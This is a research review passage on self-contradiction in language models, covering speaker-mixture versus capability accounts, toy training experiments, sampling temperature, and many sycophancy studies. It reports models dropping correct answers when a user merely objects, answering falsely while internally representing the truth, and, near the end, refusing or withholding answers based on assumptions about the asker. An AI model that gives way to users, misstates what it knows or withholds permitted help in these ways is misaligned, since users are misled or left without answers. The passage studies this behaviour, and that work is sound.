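A model that updates on evidence can still go wrong by giving a claim too much weight. Shapira and colleagues judge an update by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be true. *BASIL* (2025) similarly uses Bayes' rule to separate sycophancy from a reasonable response to what a user says. The models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, though the user's claim is not obviously better evidence.

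The evidence reading can be hard to tell apart from a change of speaker, because a sentence about a grandmother's beauty advice may be both testimony about hair and a cue about who is writing. Asking about an unrelated folk belief could help distinguish them. Testimony about shaving should change a model's answer about hair but have little effect on its answer about whether cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. A shift to a speaker who holds folk beliefs could change both answers.

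### Variance between and within speakers

If the speakers are known, the variation in a model's answers can be divided between them. Let A be 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one, and let S be the speaker. The law of total variance, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses to separate differences between questions from sampling noise, gives

Var(A) = Var(E[A | S]) + E[Var(A | S)].

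The first term is the variance between speakers, and the second is the average variance within a speaker. In the earlier example, 70% of speakers give the true answer 95% of the time and the other 30% do so 20% of the time, so a neutral prompt produces 72.5% true answers. The total variance is 0.725 × 0.275 = 0.199, which divides into

- between speakers: 0.7 × (0.95 − 0.725)² + 0.3 × (0.20 − 0.725)² = 0.118
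- within speakers: 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.081.

About 59% of the variance comes from not knowing who is speaking. Resampling the neutral prompt measures only the total variance. To separate that share from the rest, an experimenter has to fix each speaker in turn and know how often each one appears.

The within-speaker part does not directly measure missing ability. Some folk authors reject the myth, and a perfect imitator would reproduce that disagreement. Dividing the folk authors into believers and doubters would move some of the variance from the within-speaker part to the between-speaker part without changing the model's answers.

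Graham and colleagues found that wherever a model's answers varied appreciably, the variation within a framing was several times larger than the variation between framings. But their framings mostly changed the person asking, for example by adding that the user hoped shaving thickened hair. The result therefore does not show how much the answers would vary if the person answering changed.

### What each account predicts

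The two accounts make different predictions about five changes that an experimenter can make or observe.

| Change | Mixture-of-speakers account | Capability-deficit account |
|---|---|---|
| The model grows | Contradictions between speakers persist or become sharper | Contradictions eventually become rarer in all contexts |
| The prompt fixes the speaker | Most contradictions disappear | Most contradictions remain |
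| The question gets harder | Little change, unless speakers disagree more about it | More contradictions |
| The same prompt is resampled | Answers vary when the speaker is unclear and settle when it is clear | Answers vary when the model is unsure, whoever is speaking |
| The model is post-trained | Contradictions fall in ordinary chats but return when a prompt brings back other speakers | Contradictions fall only where retrieval or reasoning improves, and then for every speaker |

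Some of these tests separate the two accounts better than others. People often disagree more about hard questions, so both accounts may predict more contradictions on them. Fixing the speaker can also help the model retrieve a fact, because a prompt written like a textbook resembles the passages in which the model learned it.

Both accounts can be true of one model. As it grows, it may make fewer lapses when imitating any one speaker and also become better at telling speakers apart. If all the lapses in the example disappeared, informed speakers would always give the true answer and folk speakers would always repeat the myth. The within-speaker variance would be zero, but the total variance would rise slightly, from 0.199 to 0.210.

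A falling contradiction rate is just as hard to interpret. In Feng's tests, a dummy model that ignored its input and gave every option the same probability scored 89.4 out of 100 for coherence, higher than any real model, so consistency need not come from ability. Even when the answers also improve, the cause can remain unclear. In the original example, two answers to the neutral prompt disagree 40% of the time. If post-training raises the share of informed speakers from 70% to 95%, the model gives 91% true answers and the disagreement rate falls to 16%, although neither group's beliefs have changed. A model that learned to retrieve the fact 91% of the time, whichever speaker it was imitating, would produce the same results. A prompt in the voice of a folk author would distinguish the two models, because the first would still give the true answer only 20% of the time, and the second 91%.

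## Training experiments with known authors

Nobody knows who wrote most of a real model's training text, or what those people believed. An experimenter who creates the training text knows both, so they can check whether the trained model keeps the authors apart, averages them or favours the reliable ones. Researchers have found all three outcomes, depending mainly on whether the text identifies its author and whether the authors make the same mistakes.

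### An encyclopedia that contradicts itself

The simplest case is a toy encyclopedia, built by Andreas, that describes a small world in propositions such as "cats are mammals". A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each type writes about a third of the articles, and each article lists ten propositions that its single author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles, none of which named its author, and trained a small recurrent network, an older kind of language model, on them.

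Of the articles the network generated, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. The articles contradicted one another about as often as the original authors did, but roughly two-thirds of them each expressed one coherent set of beliefs. Andreas also trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's internal activations as input, and it identified the type of author from the fifth token of an article with 98% accuracy. That is probably close to the maximum, because if the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, one O-type author in sixteen takes the first five propositions from a single set, and even a perfect classifier would misidentify that author.

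Andreas could also choose which type of author the network imitated. Setting the network's starting state to its average over A-type articles made it write A-type text 89% of the time and O-type text otherwise. So the network could keep the types apart, because each article had one author and ten propositions to identify that author by. To imitate O-type authors well, it had to contradict itself within a single article.

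Real authors don't write random lists of facts. Andreas's more natural example is a network trained on Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked the reviewer's opinion. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) found that a classifier using the whole network was only 0.6 percentage points more accurate on film reviews than one using that neuron alone. Nearly everything the network retained about the reviewer's opinion was therefore in that neuron. Fixing its value gave less complete control over the generated text. With the neuron at its negative setting, one review began "Great little item" before complaining about how hard it was to attach. The neuron also tracks an attitude rather than a person, since the same person may have different opinions of different products.

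### Authors who are reliable in general

Knowing whether an author is usually right helps predict what that author will say on a new subject. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models learn to tell which authors are usually right. According to the paper, truthful authors share features, such as a formal style, and a model groups them into a "truthful persona" that it can apply to an author even on subjects where it has never seen that author write.

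The researchers tested the idea with invented arithmetic. Each line of training text contained an author's label and an equation, and each of the four operators had a true meaning and a false one. For example, an operator's true meaning might be addition, so that 3 and 2 give 5, and its false meaning subtraction, so that they give 1. Three authors used all four operators. Four new authors used only three, and the researchers examined what the model predicted when these authors used the fourth.

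In one version of the training text, two of the three established authors were mostly truthful about every operator and the third was mostly untruthful. The model predicted the true meaning for a newcomer who had been truthful elsewhere, and the false meaning for one who had not. In the other version, each established author was truthful about only two operators, with little overlap. The model predicted the false meaning even for the most truthful newcomer, because the most similar established author used it. The model distinguished between authors in both versions, but it treated truthfulness as a general trait only when the training text contained a group of generally truthful authors.

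Joshi and colleagues also probed the model's activations just before it answered. The probes recovered the true answer with 92–100% accuracy and the false answer with 79–96%, whichever kind of author the model was imitating. Their accuracy for the answer to an unrelated operation never exceeded 48%. The model apparently computed both answers and then selected the one that suited the author, so it could give a false answer even when it had computed the true one.

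The author labels make the model's task in this experiment easier than learning from real text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment without such labels. Each training sequence contained two statements in the same style, such as one giving a country's capital and one giving a politician's nationality. In most sequences both statements gave the correct answer, and in the rest both gave a random one. The first statement was therefore the only clue to whether the second would be correct.

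Recognizing whether a sequence is true or false reduces the prediction error by at most the binary entropy of the proportion of true sequences, which is one bit if half are true but only 0.08 bits if 99% are. Even at 99%, the model eventually learned to tell them apart. It memorized the correct answers within 1,000 batches, and at first it gave them high probability regardless of what came before. After about 7,500 batches, it abruptly began to represent true and false sequences differently, and became less confident of the correct second answer when the first was false. More training made its answers depend more on context, as the mixture-of-speakers account predicts.

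A larger model, Llama 3 8B, behaves similarly. When two false statements preceded a question instead of two true ones, the probability of the correct answer fell by a factor of 4.55. Pushing the model's activations in the direction that separates true statements from false ones tended to raise that probability again, so the model had not simply lost the fact. But the false answers in the toy version are random, so although the model can become less sure of the truth, it has no B-type author with a rival worldview to imitate.

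The argument assumes that falsehoods tend to occur together. In almost 3,000 annotated news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that events labelled as certainly false appeared in pairs about twice as often as expected by chance. This only weakly supports the assumption, because such labels normally mark events that an article presents as not having happened, and a correct article can contain several such events.

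### When a model favours one source

In the experiments so far, the models answered as whoever seemed to be writing, but the results differ when a question gives no hint of the speaker.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, gave famous people random aliases. They fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on definitions of the aliases (xyz is Cleopatra) and questions about them (what did xyz do?). Each definition began with one of two random strings that stood for its source. Definitions from the reliable source always matched the answers in the training data, while those from the unreliable source never did. In a second stage, the model trained on new definitions from both sources, without any questions. Its answers to later questions about the new aliases reflected the reliable source's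 definitions more than the unreliable one's. The effect was small but held up over 20 runs.

The questions contained no source string, so the model wasn't responding to a cue about who was speaking. A probe used while the model processed a question also failed to identify which source had defined the alias. The model seems to have learned more from the reliable source during training, rather than keeping two versions to choose between later. A failed probe is only modest evidence, though, and the probe succeeded when the researchers changed the word order of the definitions.

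The preference depended on how well the source predicted accuracy, and it disappeared when the source predicted nothing. When the source correctly predicted accuracy 95% of the time, the model learned more from the reliable source's occasional wrong definitions than from the unreliable source's occasional right ones. The preference was also stronger in larger models. It is hard to explain why the model, when asked directly whom an alias stood for, did better on definitions from a new source than on those from the reliable one. It may have learned to discount the unreliable source more than to favour the reliable one.

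Writing style can have a similar effect. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on contradictory biographies of them, half in one style and half in another. The model gave higher probability to the facts from newspaper-style biographies than to those from novel-style ones in 63.9% of comparisons. When the biographies differed in spelling instead, it gave higher probability to the facts from the correctly spelled ones in 59.5% of comparisons.

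The plain test sentences may have sounded more like a newspaper, so Li and colleagues rewrote them in the style of a novel. The newspaper's facts still came out ahead in 64.8% of the comparisons. This is a problem for the mixture-of-speakers account, which predicts that a novelistic sentence should favor the novel's facts. The test sentences were short, though, so they may have been weak cues.

The preference probably comes from agreement with other text. Li and colleagues invented newspaper names and divided them into two groups. When the rest of the data supported both groups equally, the model showed almost no preference. When it supported one group more, the model also favoured that group's claims about people whom no other text described. A source can gain this advantage by repeating a popular error. In Krestnikov's experiments, when one consistent false rule supplied 60% of the solutions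 in a corpus, the models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. When it supplied 80%, they preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs.

### How low temperature turns a mixture into a vote

A model that has only averaged its authors can still give better answers than any of them, depending on how the software samples from it. Temperature controls how random the sampling is. The software usually raises each option's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while a temperature near zero makes the software almost always choose the most probable option.

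Suppose that every chess player in the training data finds the best move in some position 40% of the time. The players' mistakes might be scattered evenly over six bad moves, so that each bad move has 10%, or they might all be the same bad move, which then has 60%. A model that reproduces these frequencies will play the best move this often:

| Temperature | Mistakes scattered over six moves | Everyone makes the same mistake |
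|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

The effect resembles a majority vote, although the winning move needs only more support than any other move, not more than half.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved that a model imitating several experts needs a low temperature to outperform the best of them. If every expert is equally likely to have written any given example, a perfect imitator at temperature 1 gets the average of the experts' scores, which can't exceed the best score. The researchers then trained models on chess games from Lichess, leaving out players above a certain rating. The models saw moves and results but no ratings. At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 both played at a level of roughly 1500.

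The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players' choices are less varied, so voting removes fewer scattered mistakes. Their data show less variety in the stronger groups' moves, but three models are too few for a strong test. For the model trained on the weakest group, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of only two percentage points per position, with larger gains in a few positions.

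Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got a more dramatic result in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, using facts about fictional people and places. They simulated 100 experts who each knew the correct version of only 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on the experts' writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but only about as many as a single expert would at temperature 1. The model had learned most of the answers, but someone who resampled it at temperature 1 would see constant contradictions and might conclude that it knew very little. Those contradictions came from the experts' writing.

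Voting can't remove a mistake that most authors share. Abreu and colleagues found that a model can still avoid such mistakes if experts write more about what they know than about what they don't. With enough such experts, accuracy was nearly perfect even when each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. In effect, the subject of the question acts as a cue, because the people who write about it most are the ones who understand it.

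They also asked questions that required two facts known to different experts. The model answered 34% correctly, and over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step, compared with 20% for simple guessing rules. No single expert could have given those answers, so a model that has learned from many speakers is not limited to repeating one of them.

Krestnikov's models show the same difference between scattered and shared mistakes. With random sampling turned off, the largest of the original models solved 52.8% of test problems after training on random errors, but only 35.5% after training on one consistent false rule.

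However, the vote takes place separately in each context. In the earlier shaving example, a model gives the true answer 72.5% of the time after a neutral prompt and 35% of the time after a prompt that suggests a folk author. Near temperature zero, these rates become 100% and 0%. If the two prompts are equally common, the total entropy stays at about 0.69, but the part that comes from differences between the prompts rises from 0.07 to 0.69. Resampling either prompt would then show no disagreement, but the model would contradict itself every time the prompt changed.

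### From small corpora to large models

These experiments show that ordinary next-token training can make a network infer who is writing, and that the network can then give a false answer while still representing the true one. Because the experimenters controlled the authors, they could also show what produces each outcome. For example, Joshi and colleagues kept the task the same and changed only which authors were truthful about which operators.

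These experiments can't show how much of a real model's incoherence comes from imitating many speakers. The experimenters chose how many authors disagreed, how strongly and how visibly, and these choices largely determine how often the model contradicts itself. Andreas gave every article a single author, whereas a web page may mix quotations, edits and anonymous comments. Most of the toy worlds are also small enough for a network to learn completely, so a lack of ability can explain little of its incoherence. Calderon and colleagues found that current models still fail to retrieve many facts they have stored, and an experiment that rules out such failures can't measure how common they are.

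Joshi and colleagues tried their idea on Alpaca, an assistant model from 2023. They fine-tuned it on correct answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on unrelated ones. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%, while training on false answers lowered it to 10%. Training on ordinary quiz questions did not improve it. Since the training facts didn't help answer the test questions, a natural explanation is that the model switched to imitating a different speaker.

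But the correct answer to a TruthfulQA question is often just "no", and a model can learn to give that answer habitually. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while untruthful training lowered it to 31%. So the evidence that fine-tuning can bring out an untruthful speaker is stronger than the evidence that it can bring out a truthful one. Nobody controlled Alpaca's pre-training text, either, so neither speaker can be traced to particular authors. Among these researchers, Krestnikov trained the largest model from scratch on text of known origin. It had about 3 billion parameters and was trained only on artificial mathematics.

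## Prompts that change who seems to be speaking or asking

We can't trace a large model's answers back to particular authors, but we can test whether its answer to a question changes when we change one sentence of the surrounding text. Suppose a model normally denies that shaving thickens hair, but agrees when the user writes "I think shaving makes hair grow back thicker". At least four things could explain the change.

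| Explanation | What the user's sentence does | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker inference | Makes it more likely that the person answering believes such myths | Answers about other folk beliefs change too |
| Evidence updating | Counts as testimony about hair | Reliable sources move the answer further than unreliable ones, and firm answers are harder to overturn |
| Word priming | Puts the word "thicker" into the context, so that it is more likely to come up again | A sentence that mentions an answer without endorsing it also works |
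| Learned compliance | Sets off a habit of giving way that the model acquired in training | An objection works even if it contains no reason and no alternative |

Several of these four mechanisms can operate at once, and few experimenters have tried to separate them all. The mixture-of-speakers account describes only one of them, speaker inference.

### Agreeing with a user and imitating one

A model that imitated the user would express the user's other beliefs too, including ones the user never mentioned, whereas a model that merely agrees with the user adopts only the stated claim. The agreeing model tells one user that shaving affects hair and the next that it doesn't, although no author in its training text need have believed both. Both claims then come from one speaker, the Assistant, which consistently sides with whichever user is present. This still counts as incoherence under Graham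 and colleagues' test.

Base models complicate this because they have no default Assistant and must infer from the text who is replying. In a forum thread about beauty tips, the next person to post often shares the views of the last one, so a base model that agrees with the last post may be predicting a like-minded stranger. It would be using the asker's words to infer who is answering. On a debating site, the same kind of inference would lead it to disagree.

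Whether base models agree with users is therefore informative, but the first two answers conflicted. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) recounts the dispute. In 2022 Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already agreed with a user's stated opinion, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023 the writer nostalgebraist repeated one of their tests, about opinions on language research, on OpenAI's base models. Those models agreed with the user at close to the chance rate, and only OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user. Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in the larger base versions of Google's PaLM, and more of it after instruction tuning.

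Newer base models behave more like the ones Perez and colleagues tested. In that test, users describe their background and beliefs, then ask which of two positions on politics, philosophy or language research the model supports. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran the test on three recent open base models in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. Among replies that took a clear position, about 72% sided with the user, where 50% would be neutral. The training of at least one of the three, Olmo 3, had already included instruction data, so it may have learned something about how assistants reply.

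The test cannot show why a model agrees with the user. The model may be using the political opinions in the biography as a strong cue about the kind of conversation it is in, but a trained habit of pleasing users would produce the same choice. Questions with a correct answer are more useful for separating these explanations, because an experimenter can vary how good the user's evidence is.

### How far a claim moves an answer

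Yao and colleagues begin from a problem with the usual measure of sycophancy, the share of answers that change. A model may keep its answer because it gave the user's claim little weight, or because it was so sure beforehand that the claim made no difference. They measure the two separately. Firmness is the lead that the model's own answer has over the answer that the claim names:

firmness = ln p(own answer) − ln p(named answer).

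The push is how much the claim reduces this lead. The model can switch to the named answer only if the push is at least as large as the firmness.

Suppose a base model gives "no" a probability of 75% on the shaving question and "yes" 25%, a lead of 1.1 in log-odds. If the user's opinion reduces that lead by 2, "no" falls to 29% and the answer changes. A post-trained model that starts at 98% has a lead of 3.9, so the same reduction leaves "no" at 87%. Counting changed answers would make the second model look less sycophantic, even though the opinion shifted the log-odds equally in both.

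They applied the measure to 13 checkpoints (saved versions of a model at different stages of training) from five lineages, each running from a base model to its post-trained descendants. The models were versions of Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Tülu 3 starts from the Llama 3.1 base model. Each checkpoint answered questions from four multiple-choice datasets, first without any claim about the answer and then with a one-sentence claim such as "I think the answer is B". The researchers recorded the probability the checkpoint gave each letter.

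Post-training made the models much firmer, multiplying the lead by between two and twenty, but changed accuracy by only a few points on three of the four datasets. The post-trained models changed their answers less often than their base models mainly because of this larger lead, not because the claims had less effect on them. The same firmness would also make a model less likely to give up a wrong answer when a user correctly disagrees.

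Within one model, the push varied by at most a factor of two or three between loosely and firmly held answers, while the lead grew much more. Evidence of a fixed strength should have roughly this effect. By Bayes' rule, a source that is right 90% of the time shifts the log-odds of a yes-or-no answer by ln 9, or about 2.2, whatever the starting odds. But word priming could also add a roughly constant amount, so the pattern doesn't establish that models treat the claim as evidence.

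Varying the source of the claim is more revealing. The extra sentence could come from the user, a professor, a stranger or a note on a desk, in stronger or weaker wording. Yao and colleagues picked ten comparisons, such as whether a professor moves the model more than a stranger who is nearly always wrong. In 196 of 200 cases, the released model ranked the two as its base model did. The ranking of sources therefore comes mostly from pre-training. Post-training changed how much the sources differed in influence.

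However, much of the effect doesn't depend on the source. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't endorse B, but it had between half and all of the effect of a professor saying that the answer was B, and between a third and three quarters of the effect of the strongest sentence, in which the user insisted on B. This is word priming, and researchers who compare a user's claim only with a prompt with no added sentence will count it as deference.

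In the base models, attributing an answer to a professor or the user raised its log-odds by about one unit more than just mentioning it did, which multiplies the odds of that answer by about 2.7. Post-training increased this extra effect to between two and four units in Olmo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, and left it roughly unchanged in the models descended from Llama 3.1.

The remaining effect poorly matches what careful weighing of evidence would produce. If the stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time" is wrong 19 times in 20, with mistakes spread evenly over the wrong options, then the stranger's choice of B should make B about six times less likely relative to each other option. The base models treated this claim about like a bare mention. Post-training led models to give the unreliable stranger's claim less weight. The reduction was usually small, though it reached about four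 units in the larger Qwen2.5 assistants. No claim pushed any of the 13 main checkpoints away from the option it named.

The models also tended to follow an insistent user further than a professor. When the user and the professor each stated an opinion plainly, the result depended on model size. Among the Qwen2.5 base models, the one with 7 billion parameters followed the user half a unit further, while the one with 72 billion followed the professor half a unit further. Larger models may learn more about who tends to be right, or they may just predict better how a text continues after quoting a professor, since such texts usually go on to treat the professor as correct. These two explanations are hard to tell apart for a base model.

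One small result points more directly to speaker inference. When Yao and colleagues labelled the lines "User:" and "Assistant:" for the Olmo 2 base model, the professor became more influential than the user. The labels identify who is answering but give no evidence about the question. This result comes from a single model, though, and the researchers didn't check whether the labels changed its answers in other ways.

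### Giving way to an objection

People also challenge a model after it has answered. Yao and colleagues let each model answer and then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," without suggesting another answer or giving a reason. They could test only three of the base models properly, because the Olmo 2 base model stopped answering with a letter in the second turn.

Those three largely kept their answers. To compare models fairly, the researchers sorted the questions each model had answered correctly into fifths by firmness. On the main dataset, the base models gave up at most 20% of their answers in every fifth, except for Qwen2.5 in its two least firm fifths. The released assistants gave up more than half of their answers in the least firm fifth and between 6% and 52% in the firmest. Every post-trained checkpoint gave up answers more often than its base model at each level of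 firmness. In Tülu 3, this was most frequent after supervised fine-tuning, and preference optimization reduced it. In Olmo 2, it increased at every stage.

Naming an alternative had a larger effect. The post-trained models followed "I think the answer is B" on 12–52% of the questions they could answer when it came before the question, and on 61–100% when it came as a reply to their answer. The post-trained versions of Olmo 2 changed all of their firmest answers. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a fixed amount of evidence should change weak answers but not strong ones. Qwen2.5's assistant was an exception and changed only about a quarter of its firmest answers.

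Word priming can't explain why a bare objection makes a model give way, because the objection contains no answer to repeat. Evidence updating explains little of it, unless the models assume that users who object are usually right. Speaker inference could explain it in principle, since a model might conclude from the objection that the person answering tends to make mistakes. But the base models, the ones that have to guess who is answering, mostly didn't react this way. The simplest reading is that post-training made giving way part of the Assistant's character.

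It is less certain that this starts in post-training. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages and found that models in most lineages gave in to a user's disagreement before post-training began. They used short moral stories, such as one about someone who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. They wrote the assistant's first verdict, sometimes "wrong" and sometimes "acceptable", and then had the user disagree. To account for models that change their verdict without any pressure, they compared the effect of disagreement with that of a neutral remark by the user.

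Olmo 3 7B became more likely to reverse its verdict in response to an opposing opinion just as instruction data entered its training mix. The extra chance of a reversal rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps. It also began to give way more often to bare objections 2,000 steps later. So the base model had learned this assistant habit from examples of assistants, before its official post-training. In Apertus, a Swiss open model, the extra chance stayed low until supervised fine-tuning, when it rose from 10 to 27 points. K2-Horizon 3.7B gave way from the first checkpoint the researchers could measure.

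Two differences in method may explain much of the disagreement with Yao and colleagues. First, somebody else wrote the verdicts attributed to the model. A model is probably less likely to defend a verdict it didn't produce, and it might have rejected half of these anyway. Second, the two groups tested mostly different base models, and the stage at which giving way appears seems to depend on where the developer put the example dialogues.

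Huang and Cai also looked at which stories made a model give way, and here post-training mattered much more. They predicted each story's effect on a released model from earlier checkpoints, after allowing for how the earlier checkpoint behaved without pressure. For Tülu 3 8B, using its own checkpoint after preference optimization removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while using the best available model that other developers had trained from the same base removed 19%. Two assistants trained from the same base, with similar average scores, can therefore contradict themselves on different questions.

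### Attention heads that carry an opinion

Stated opinions and bare objections also affect a model through largely different parts of its network. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked for these parts among attention heads, small components that bring information from earlier words to the point where the model answers. They took science questions that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered correctly when the user gave no opinion but got wrong after the user wrote "I believe the answer is (B)". They recorded a head's output in a run without the opinion and inserted it into a run with the opinion. If this restored the correct answer, the head had helped to carry the opinion.

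Replacing the output of four attention heads cut the share of answers that wrongly agreed with the stated opinion from 100% to 13.5%. Information about the opinion reached the answer position at around layer 12 of 32, before the model began to settle on an answer at layer 17.

To test for word priming, the researchers had users describe an answer without naming it, for example by referring to hydrogen as the lightest and most abundant element, which forms the bulk of stars. Eight of the ten most important heads were the same as before, and none of the ten met the standard criteria for a head that copies repeated text. So models can follow an opinion that shares no words with the answer. Yao and colleagues measured a strong effect from merely mentioning an answer. The two findings are compatible, because a sentence like "I think the answer is B" can influence the model both as an opinion and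 as a mention of the answer.

The heads seem to carry a pointer to the option the user favours. When Chen and colleagues moved a head's output into an unrelated question, it had only about a fifth of the effect of output from heads that retrieve answers, which suggests that it means little without the original list of options. These experiments give no evidence that the heads carry information about what kind of person the user is, which speaker inference would require.

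Only four of the ten most important heads were the same when the prompt was "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Several of the others encoded the model's original, correct answer and appeared to suppress it. This fits the view that following a claim and yielding to an objection are separate behaviors.

The researchers repeated the main test on the Llama 3.1 base model. Seven of the assistant's ten strongest opinion heads were already among the base model's most important, but on average the ten had more than twice as much effect in the assistant. Heads that retrieve answers hardly changed. Post-training therefore seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism rather than created a new one.

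A base model doesn't tie "I" to a fixed speaker, so Chen and colleagues replaced the user's opinion with the statement "The answer is (B)" in the prompts for both models. The result shows that the base model had a way of carrying forward a claim from earlier in the text, but not that it deferred to a user, since there was no user in the prompt.

### How preference training can amplify agreement

Many researchers blame sycophancy on human raters, who tend to like replies that agree with them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this explanation holds. In the ideal case, reinforcement learning from human feedback turns the original model's probabilities into

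p_new(reply) ∝ p_old(reply) × exp(β × reward),

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. If replies either agree with a false belief or correct it, training multiplies the odds of agreement by the ratio of the average exp(β × reward) among agreeing replies to the average among correcting ones.

If this ratio is 2, a model that agreed with the shaving myth 30% of the time would agree 46% of the time after preference training, while a model that agreed 1% of the time would rise only to 2%. Preference training can amplify only an existing tendency to agree, and it has very little effect where the original model already gives the same answer almost every time.

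Whether agreement rises or falls depends on the raters. Each pair of an agreeing and a correcting reply has some log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing one. If the reward model can reproduce the ratings exactly and training is gentle, agreement rises when the average of these log-odds over all pairs is positive. Agreement can therefore fall even when raters prefer it most of the time. For example, if they prefer the agreeing reply with 60% probability in nine pairs out of ten, but with only 1% probability in the tenth, the average is slightly negative.

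The three researchers then scored sets of 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on about 30–40% of prompts. The researchers also had a model write several replies and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies increased agreement on the prompts where agreeing replies had the higher average reward, and reduced it on the rest. Preference training could therefore make an assistant less coherent on some questions and more coherent on others.

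Studies of real training stages also give mixed results. Yang and colleagues gave three sycophancy tests to Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 at each stage. After supervised fine-tuning, every model already scored at least 92% as high as it did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine model-test combinations, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On a test of how readily models validate and excuse users who ask for advice, base models scored 41–53% and fine-tuned models scored 75–84%.

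Human preferences could still be responsible, because much of the fine-tuning data was written by other assistants that had been through preference training. But human ratings don't explain everything, since Olmo 3's largest jump in agreement with users' opinions, from 82% to 94%, came during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where no human rates the replies.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that preference training had a larger effect on the same Olmo 3 model. They measured how often it dropped a correct answer when given one of 11 short challenges. The rate rose from 12% after supervised fine-tuning to 32% after direct preference optimization. Yang and colleagues had found a rise of only three points in their test, from 61% to 64%, but their challenges escalated to arguments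 and citations. The model already gave way to those most of the time, so the rate had less room to rise.

The training data contained no examples of the behavior. Only 4% of it consisted of longer conversations, and the chosen replies agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones. The behavior apparently came from which model wrote each reply. In half of the data, the large model Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen reply and the small model Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The large model gave way to challenges 22.5 times as often as the small one. When Blank and colleagues trained on this half alone, the resulting model gave way 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels, so that training favored the small model's replies, the rate fell to 0.6%.

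Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates of giving way accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Tülu 3's preference data came from a varied pool of models, and its rate of giving way fell slightly during preference training. When the researchers regenerated the replies with the two Qwen models, the rate more than doubled.

This result is among the more interesting for the mixture-of-speakers account because the students acquired a trait from text that did not display it. One interpretation is that training taught them to write like one author and unlike another, and that they picked up the first author's trait in the process. Yet the Assistant now has this habit in every chat, and a user's objection triggers it without introducing a new speaker.

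### Facts about the person asking

A prompt can also describe the user without stating an opinion about the answer. In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) put such descriptions before factual questions. For instance, a user asking where the biologist Jürgen Aschoff studied medicine might be described as a doctoral student in the field or as an aspiring shipbroker. They tested six models, all now old, and instructed them to be objective.

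Irrelevant descriptions of the asker lowered accuracy most in the weakest models. On biomedical research questions, Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 40% to 18% when the asker was described as someone unconnected to the subject, and rose to 48% when the asker was someone likely to pose the question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 53% to 44% with an unconnected asker and rose to 55% with a likely one. On easier trivia, the stronger models' accuracy barely changed.

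A description of the user isn't evidence about the answer and rarely contains it, so evidence updating and word priming don't explain the description's effect. Speaker inference looks more promising, since a model that imitated the user would do better with a biologist than with a shipbroker, but it doesn't fit other results. On one set of short factual questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 32% with no description, 15% when the user was described as gullible and 16% when the user was described as a sceptic who demanded sources. A model imitating the user should have done better with the sceptic. Claude 3 Sonnet was also slightly more accurate on these questions when the user was described as a beginner than as a leading expert.

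Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 cases in which an unrelated description of the user changed whether the answer was correct, and gave some cases more than one label. In 868 cases, the model said it did not know something it had answered, or could answer, without the description. In 229 it held back information based on assumptions about what the user wanted, and in 206 it refused because the question seemed irrelevant to the user. It took on the user's identity in only 35. For example, when a user described as an orthodontist asked which river flows through the Iron Gate gorge, the model replied that its own knowledge was mostly about dentistry.

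Imitation of the user therefore did occur, but in under 2% of these cases. Most of the failures look like an assistant trying too hard to tailor its reply. A model that says it doesn't know a fact may still have it available, so a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks an ability or is imitating a different speaker.

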